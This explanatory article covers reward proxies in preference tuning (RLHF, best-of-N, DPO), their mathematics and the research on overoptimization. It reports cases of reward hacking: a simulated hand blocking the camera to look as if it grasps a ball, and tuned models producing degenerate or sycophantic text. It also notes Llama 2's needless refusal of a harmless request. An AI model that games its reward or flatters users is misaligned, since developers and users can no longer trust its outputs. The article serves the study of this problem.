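# Human-Chosen Reward Proxies in Preference Tuning and How They Are Gamed

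## How human ratings become a training reward

Preference tuning is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, so that people rate its answers more highly. Before this stage, the model has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing, which gives it a lot of knowledge but also leads it to reproduce people's mistakes. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it half the time.

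The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chatbot toward answers that network scores highly. WKNO's *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026) reports that people working with OpenAI were still reviewing ChatGPT conversations in November 2026 to improve the system.

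The score used in this process is a reward proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. Gaming the proxy means raising the score in ways that do not serve its purpose, whether or not anyone intends to.

### Why helpfulness needs a stand-in

A program can check some kinds of work, for example by running code against tests or verifying a formal proof line by line. But nobody has written a program that checks whether an answer was helpful, and the reason is fairly clear from what "helpful" covers.

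*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, distinguishes helpfulness from pleasing the user. In its running example, a user asks for a bug fix. The user wants that bug gone but also wants the whole program to work, so a good answer points out other bugs. They probably expect the code to stay in the same programming language, without thinking to say so. They may insist on a fix that the model rates as inferior, and that is their decision to make. If they mention that their boss will fire them unless the code works, their stress may deserve some attention too. A formula for all this would need facts missing from the conversation, some of which become known only weeks later, and a rule for weighing the considerations against each other.

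Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* starts from the premise that no universally good reward function for chatbots exists. Developers instead rely on paid raters, and bet that their judgments in a controlled setting match what users will want later.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually start with a language model already trained on examples of good answers. This model, called the base policy, assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Developers draw two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. They use many such choices, called preference data, to train a reward model to predict which answers raters will prefer. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number, the answer's score. Developers then tune the language model to produce answers with high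 predicted scores. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly collect new comparisons after some rounds of tuning, because tuning leads the model toward unfamiliar kinds of answers, where the reward model is least accurate.

Raters are asked to compare responses rather than mark them out of ten because marking takes more effort and raters use the scale differently. One may give a seven to a response that another would give a five. But a comparison records only which response the rater preferred, not by how much.

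A statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns these wins and losses back into numbers. It gives each answer a reward r and sets the chance that answer A beats answer B at

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at t = 0. Suppose raters prefer A in 75% of comparisons. The odds are 3 to 1, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, and so r(A) − r(B) = ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% win rate implies a gap of ln 9, about 2.20, and an even split implies no gap at all. Only differences count. Adding 100 to every reward for a given prompt changes no prediction, so a score on its own means nothing.

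To fit the reward model, training minimizes −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all recorded comparisons. Suppose 75 of 100 votes prefer A to B. The average loss is 0.69 when A and B have equal rewards, and it falls to its minimum of 0.56 when A's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. Widening the gap to 2 raises the loss to 0.63, because the loss on the 25 votes for B grows by more than the loss on the 75 votes for A shrinks.

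All of this assumes that one number per answer can represent what people prefer. The usual justification is von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that preferences obeying a few axioms behave as if they came from a single utility function. One of these axioms is transitivity, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's textbook says that essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. Preferences change while people are labeling, depend on framing, and can be circular on complex questions, which no set of numbers can reproduce. Sriraman and Block (2026) argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if comparisons are the only evidence available, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering of answers.

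A reward model fitted to comparisons can favor the type of answer that a rater values less on average. Casper and colleagues imagine a rater who always values type A answers at 1. The rater values type B answers at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, having overlooked their merit. Even with those mistakes, type B averages 4. Yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives A a higher reward than B by ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

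### Tuning against the score

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the language model for the highest score it can get. Developers hold back somewhat. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tuning looks for the policy that maximizes

expected reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned policy ‖ base policy).

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model has moved from the base model. It is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of each answer's tuned probability divided by its base probability, and it equals zero when nothing has changed. β is the optimization strength, and a larger β weakens the penalty. Many papers, including *Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the penalty by β, so their β is the reciprocal of this one. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model near the kinds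 of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Casper and colleagues report that without the penalty, language models trained this way often drift into nonsensical text.

The problem has an exact solution:

tuned probability = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Real training algorithms, such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), reach this only approximately, by many small adjustments to the network.

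For the two earlier answers with a reward gap of ln 3, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by 3 to the power β. If the base policy gives them equal probability, the tuned model gives A 75% of the time at β = 1, which is exactly the raters' split. It gives A 90% of the time at β = 2 and 99.6% at β = 5, even though one rater in four preferred B. The same arithmetic applies to anything the reward favors, including the raters' biases. A low starting probability limits this effect when β is small. If A starts at 1% and B at 99%, A rises only to 2.9% at β = 1, but to 71% at β = 5.

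Developers can also use a reward model without any further training. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers from the base policy, score them all and keep the top one. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the chosen answer beats a single ordinary draw at most N/(N + 1) of the time, and that the KL divergence from the base policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. Four draws therefore give a win rate of up to 80% with a divergence of no more than 0.64, and a hundred draws give up to 99% with no more than 3.62. The divergence formula is only an upper bound, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. For example, if the model has just two equally likely answers, one good and one bad, the chance of ending with the bad one is 1/2^N, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, however large N gets. The win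 rates are based on the reward model's own scores, so they reflect real quality only as far as those scores do.

Best-of-N uses only the ranking of answers and ignores the size of the gaps between their rewards. Doubling every reward would not change its choices, but in the tuning formula it would have the same effect as doubling β. Sriraman and Block defend the method partly for this reason. They prove that if the reward model orders typical pairs of answers nearly correctly, best-of-N with a well-chosen N does as well as any method can at winning true comparisons. With a large N, however, the search finds poor answers that score high. They propose a variant that penalizes answers the base policy would be unlikely to give, and prove that its performance does not decay as N grows.

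Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. Their starting point is the tuning formula above, solved for the reward:

reward = (1/β) × ln(tuned probability / base probability) + (1/β) × ln Z.

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the Z terms cancel in that difference. This leaves a formula for the raters' choices in terms of the language model's own probabilities, so developers can train the model directly on the comparisons, raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's. In the running example, DPO's ideal end point is the same as before, with the odds of A over B growing by a factor of 3 to the power β. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters,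 small by later standards, DPO matched or beat PPO-based tuning on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, which makes training much simpler, but it still relies on the same proxy. It uses the same ratings and also assumes that they come from a single score. Lambert notes that methods like DPO are still prone to overoptimization, in which further gains in the proxy make the answers worse.

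### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the general principle in 1975, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The better-known wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces this wording to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

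As a slogan, Goodhart's law explains too much, since plenty of targets work tolerably well. *Embedded Agency* (2019) separates several mechanisms behind it, two of which matter most for the mathematics here. The first is imperfect correlation between proxy and goal. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets decent players, but not the best ones. The second is extrapolation, where proxy and goal agree over the ordinary range but hard selection leads outside it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes preference tuning in these terms. Early on, a higher score goes with better answers. Strong optimization then moves the model toward kinds of answers that the reward model's training data hardly covered, where superficial features dominate the score. Experiments have since measured this rise and fall in answer quality.

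How much harm comes from optimizing a proxy depends on the proxy's largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where extra optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it does damage. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount. The tuning formula shows why. Suppose the base policy gives a worthless answer one time in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores that answer 20 points above everything else. At β = 1 the answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(20), about 485 million, and the tuned model gives it 99.8% of the time. The KL penalty for this change is about 14, less than the 20 points of added reward.

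Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a formal version of this intuition. When large errors in the reward are rare enough (a "light" tail), loosening the KL penalty still makes the model more useful. When they are more common (a "heavy" tail), some policies get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the base model, with or without the penalty. The reward models they measured appeared light-tailed, which is mildly reassuring about those models but little evidence about later sources of reward. They also warn that heavy tails are common in real-world data.

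### Three ways a proxy can fail

When a tuned model earns a high score for a poor answer, the fault may lie in the ratings, in the network developers fitted to them, or in what the raters were judging. Casper and colleagues document all three kinds of fault, though they sort their list of problems mainly by the pipeline step where each arises.

Ratings can be wrong. A tired or hurried rater picks an answer that the same rater would reject after checking it, and a confident tone makes this mistake more likely. Even with no time limit, raters in an experiment cited by Casper and colleagues missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. The natural response is to use raters with more expertise and give them better tools.

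Sound ratings can still produce a bad reward model, because many different scoring rules fit the same comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model can predict the raters' choices fairly well by counting words, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better. This happens when the data has too few comparisons between short good answers and long bad ones.

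Preference tuning can fail even when raters accurately report which answer they like and the reward model accurately predicts their preferences. RLHF measures approval, and the answer people like may not be the one that serves them. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's view at the expense of accuracy, as a feature of the preferences themselves rather than a failure of reward modeling. Hiring more raters of the same kind or training a larger network would only measure approval more precisely. To fix the problem, the developer has to change what raters judge or bring in another source of judgment.

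Routine testing catches some of these failures better than others. Developers usually check a reward model against comparisons they held back from training, which can expose a network that counts words. A network that has absorbed the raters' blind spots or their fondness for agreement will tend to pass, because the held-back comparisons contain the same flaws. The symptom also doesn't always reveal the cause. Lambert recalls that in 2023 Meta's Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a running program, because it said harming processes or living beings is unethical. He warns against blaming the training method alone, even though the refusal looks like a network reacting to a single word. The developers' data guidelines set the balance between caution and help, and the instructions the model received in deployment also contributed. If, under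 those guidelines, raters had to prefer a refusal whenever in doubt, the reward model may have accurately predicted ratings that measured caution.

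## Early rewards learned from human comparisons, 2017 to 2022

Researchers used human comparisons to train simulated robots and video-game players before anyone used them to tune a chatbot. Small experiments of this kind date from at least 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up to large neural networks, and some of the method's typical failures appeared in the same project.

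### Backflips, Pong and an empty grasp

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train machines to do tasks that people can recognize when done well but can't easily demonstrate or put into a formula, such as scrambling an egg. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions, and training reinforces those that earn reward. This can take thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to watch. The researchers therefore had people judge less than 1% of it and trained a reward model on those judgments to score the rest.

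Contractors watched two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The reward model scored every moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry formula used the total as the clip's reward. The team's one change to the formula was to assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

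Comparisons were easier for people to give consistently, and they also had an advantage unrelated to human raters. On the robot tasks, fitting the reward model to the true numerical rewards worked much worse than fitting it to comparisons, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither kind of data was consistently better.

With about 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the game's own score. An agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it learned little from the score, while raters gave credit for any progress toward passing. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level. Nobody had a reward formula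 for a backflip, but a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so rallies repeated the same moves endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the agent learned to maximize that part. They concluded that people need to keep judging the agent's behavior as it changes.

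In a better-known failure from this research, a simulated robot hand was meant to grasp a ball but learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe this as tricking the reward model, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* lists it as a case where raters choose something that only appears to match their intent. Rater error seems the better explanation, since the raters were judging video, and from the wrong angle a hand in front of a ball looks like it is holding it. A second camera might have helped, but more comparisons of the same clips would not have.

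### Copied summaries and a flipped sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Raters read four continuations of a text and picked the best. For simple matters of style, 5,000 of these choices were enough. Raters preferred the tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% of the time when it was vivid description.

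Summarization went less well, because the model mostly copied from its source. After training on 60,000 human choices, its summaries beat summaries written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found these win rates worrying and looked closer. The model was lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. A program that just copied the first three sentences beat the tuned model in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

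The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is true, so raters could save time by relying on the first check. Ziegler and colleagues admitted that they had failed to detect and penalize this shortcut. They agreed with each other about 60% of the time but with the raters only about 40% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%.

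Copying was an easy way to be truthful, which raters had reason to value, so it would be too harsh to call all of it gaming. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each type, they judged 26 of the tuned model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19, and its errors often came from swapping names or merging unrelated facts. But the ratings couldn't show how much of the tuned model's success came from accuracy rather than the raters' shortcut, because the same pool of raters supplied both the training data and the final evaluation.

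In another accident in the project, a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored whatever the reward model scored lowest. That alone would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the reward model had learned this standard well, so the language model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop a run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt an assembly line.

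### Better than human summaries, then much worse

The next attempt at summaries fixed much of the rating problem. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected comparisons in large batches and stayed in close contact with their raters. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves.

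Raters preferred a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Raters still preferred the summaries of the best tuned model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time after a correction for their greater length.

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they trained policies with different KL penalties and had people compare the results with the human summaries. Light tuning improved the summaries. With stronger tuning, the predicted quality kept rising while raters judged the summaries to be worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' choices.

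The most heavily tuned policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, so its summaries were typically around exp(250) times more likely than before tuning. One user had posted that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The model's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its other summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but they followed the same template, with three question marks in the middle and usually a misspelled plea for help near the end.

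The pleas may have come from a quirk in the data. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a question at the end must often have been a sign of a faithful summary. Stiennon and colleagues tested some of their reward models on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, adding "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the version with the added question about two times in three, while the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred it only about one time in four.

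ROUGE, an older automatic score for summaries, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. As they drew more, quality peaked earlier and much lower than it did with their reward models, which were learned from human comparisons. Optimizing too hard for the learned rewards also eventually made summaries worse.

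### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing the whole curve with human raters would take an enormous number of comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then tuned language models against the proxies and checked the gold score at each stage.

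They measured distance from the base policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward, one for best-of-N sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

The base policy's average reward is set to zero. The constants a and b depend on the tuning method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast answers improve at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement runs out. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it later predicted the results for 60,000.

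Both formulas have a peak. For best-of-N, the reward is a·d − b·d². Its slope, a − 2b·d, reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the reward is a²/(4b). (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/(2b), the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) The reward falls back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance at the peak and therefore four times the KL divergence there.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, which reaches zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). The reward peaks there, at b·exp(a/b − 1). The gains vanish at d = exp(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the distance at the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence there. This formula probably fails very close to the base policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

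This example uses illustrative values for best-of-N, a = 1 and b = 0.25, because the paper shows its fitted values in graphs. The KL column uses the earlier best-of-N formula, ln N − (N − 1)/N.

| Answers drawn (N) | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

In this case, a developer who draws 22,000 answers does no better than one who draws six. A proxy with b half as large would peak at a KL divergence of 16, where this one has lost all its gains, and its peak would be twice as high.

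Imperfect correlation, one of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, can't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, half of any gain in the proxy is then a real gain in the gold score, so selecting harder would still improve answers. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation, which occurs when tuning produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from.

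Larger proxies were harder to exploit. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for proxies of every size, while b shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. Small changes in b have a large effect on the peak because b appears inside an exponential. With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686 on held-out pairs, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

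The size of the language model made little difference, which is surprising because a more capable model might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and had less to gain, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models able to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

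Their formula may also explain why fresh comparisons help, as they did on Pong. Suppose developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds and train a new proxy before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the fitted curve predicts that the final gold reward rises by b·d·ln k. The team did not test this prediction.

### What a synthetic judge leaves out

The experiment treats the gold model's preferences as correct by definition, including any that reflect human biases absorbed from its training data. It therefore leaves out the errors people make when they tire, take shortcuts or are fooled by a camera angle. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. The curves measure the errors of a network fitted to labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

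In one example from the experiment, the language model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 30,000, the answer the proxy scored highest began "A pothole is a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity", and the gold model gave it 0.55. The gold model therefore rated the pothole answer above the sponge, though few people would prefer it.

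Stiennon and colleagues used human judges and saw the same rise and fall, which is good evidence that the curve isn't an artifact of the synthetic setup. But human judges can only penalize flaws they notice. They could see that "stubbornly postponees" was bad writing. If tuning had instead produced smooth summaries with subtle errors, their ratings might have kept rising.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

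Skalse and colleagues formalized the question of whether some proxies are safe to optimize without limit. They call a proxy "hackable" if it ranks one policy above another while the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house. The owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy rewards cleaning only some of them. If it gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, the robot can't game it, because a set of cleaned rooms with a higher proxy score never contains fewer rooms. If the proxy counts only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which leaves the owner with one clean room instead of two.

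Even the safe version fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, on a random half of all days, scores an average of 0.5 on the two-room proxy, while one that cleans only the kitchen every day scores zero. The proxy therefore ranks the first policy higher, even though it gives the owner half a clean room a day on average and the second gives a whole one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If a machine may choose among all randomized policies, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, apart from the useless case in which one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A simplified version of the proof shows why:

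1. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never contradict each other, and neither is constant. Then some policy is best by both measures, and another is worst by both.
2. Let the machine toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability p and the worst one otherwise. As p goes from 0 to 1, this mixture passes through every possible score on both measures.
3. Any other policy ties with the mixture at some value of p on the true reward, and at some value on the proxy. If those values differed, a mixture between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which step 1 rules out.
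4. The two values must therefore be equal for every policy, and so both measures rank all policies identically.

Language models are randomized policies, since they assign probabilities to answers. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only those that act almost predictably, because it covers any set of policies with some volume, however small. That should include the policies near the base policy, where a KL penalty keeps a model. However, unhackable proxies that simplify the true reward do exist when there are only finitely many policies to choose from.

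The result is a weaker practical warning than it sounds, though, because it shows that a bad pair of policies exists but not how bad the pair is or whether training would reach it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, since it counts policies with a high true reward and a low proxy score that training would never find. Their example is a dishwashing agent, which is unlikely to solve climate change while learning its task. They also note that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

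*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking less strictly. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs only when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. In the best-of-N example above, answers start getting worse after 147 draws, but hacking in this sense begins only beyond 24 million. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that its method produces corrected proxies that cannot be hacked in this sense.

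### How far a KL penalty helps

The usual protection against overoptimization is the KL penalty, and the evidence for it is mixed. Gao and colleagues left it out of most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added it, the gold score at any given KL divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done, which is still useful to a developer who knows where the gold score peaks. They warn that other settings might give a different result.

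Kwa and colleagues prove their theorem about heavy-tailed errors by moving a tiny amount of probability onto answers with enormous mistaken scores. Suppose the scores have a heavy tail, and the chance that the base policy produces an answer scoring above t is 1/t². At t = 1,000, that is one answer in a million. A tuned policy that gives such answers 1% of the time gains at least about 10 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. At t = 1,000,000, giving such answers once in 100,000 times produces the same gain, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.00015. The other answers are unchanged, so the model is hardly any more useful than before.

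Kwa and colleagues found no way to get a large gain in average score at a small KL divergence in the reward models they examined. They searched for strings of text that would get extreme scores from Starling 7B-alpha, an openly available reward model. If a policy had produced the best string in 1% of its outputs, its average score would have risen by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The string was so unlikely under the base policy that the KL penalty would have discouraged its use.

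But they examined only two reward models, and their reassuring theorem for light-tailed errors assumes that the errors are independent of true quality, which they think is probably false for real reward models. For example, if a reward model overrates confident answers, its errors depend on the same features as quality does. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. Capping the reward would prevent the extreme case, in which an answer scores a million points.

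### Overoptimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and coauthors looked for the same rise and fall in direct preference optimization (DPO), which he had helped introduce. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three methods showed consistent overoptimization at different KL budgets. The team lacked the computing power to test larger models.

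One likely reason is that DPO's formula compares only the two answers in each recorded pair. Training can raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's while making both less likely, and the lost probability goes to answers that no rater saw. With a separate reward model, developers can at least score those answers, though unreliably.

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes hump-shaped performance curves as common among direct methods. Its variant, ε-DPO, controls the strength of the KL penalty and reached a higher peak than ordinary DPO. Better control of the penalty can therefore raise peak performance, though a penalty alone doesn't remove the hump.

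### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as the square root of ln M or of K, whichever is smaller. The developer should therefore increase K with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since too small a K wastes data and too large a K allows more divergence than the data can support.

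The intuition comes from a simple selection problem in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve and a developer can pick only among answers that appear in the comparisons. With M comparisons, the developer has at most 2M answers to choose from. The expected quality of the best of n answers grows only as the square root of ln n, so beyond a certain point, finding a better answer takes many more comparisons.

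To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy reached with up to 8,192 draws. For the smallest proxy, the square-root rule explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, a logarithm explained 99.0%, and a straight line, in which doubling the data doubles the gain, explained only 57%. The square root's advantage over the logarithm was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when the team randomly changed about a third of the labels.

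If the rule holds, more data brings sharply diminishing returns. By the formula alone, increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The experiment shares the main limitation of the 2022 study because a reward model supplied every label. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and they leave tests with human raters and full training to later work.

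## Hiring and instructing raters since 2020

A network supplied every label in the experiments with synthetic judges. When people supply the labels, a developer must decide whom to hire, whose questions they will judge, what to tell them and which of their labels to keep. Each decision affects the proxy because it changes what the reward model learns to score highly.

Two papers published in early 2022 describe these decisions in detail. OpenAI used raters' rankings to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an instruction-following forerunner of ChatGPT. Anthropic used crowdworkers' choices to train an assistant meant to be helpful and harmless.

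### Who rates, and whose questions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the team of about 40 contractors that OpenAI hired for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a four-part test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers, wrote answers to delicate prompts, and named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels on the flagging and ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They added the question about cultural groups because they could not legally hire by demographic group.

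Nineteen of Ouyang and colleagues' contractors answered a voluntary survey. Of the respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, about three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. Selecting people who agree with the researchers also builds the researchers' judgment into the proxy. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aligned the model to a specific group's preferences rather than to "human values" in general.

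Anthropic screened its raters much more lightly. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recruited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers assessed these workers by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. They didn't filter anyone by the quality of their choices. When they later checked about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, although they suspected this sample was unrepresentative.

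OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the 33,207 prompts used to train its reward model, and contractors wrote the rest. For most of the project, customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees, so the group leaned toward people in the company's own networks. The contractors had to infer a customer's purpose from the prompt's text alone.

At Anthropic, crowdworkers wrote the messages themselves, saw two replies and picked one to continue the conversation. They therefore did not have to guess what the user meant. But someone paid to invent a request has less reason to care whether the answer is right than someone who will act on it.

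### What the instructions reward

OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labeled training data. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since this was "what we really care about". The evaluation instructions made an exception for low-stakes tasks in which one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless.

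The reward model therefore learned priorities that its makers did not fully share. They avoided putting harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the language model to refuse some requests, and they hadn't decided which ones. An answer that is risky in one product may be fine in another, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests.

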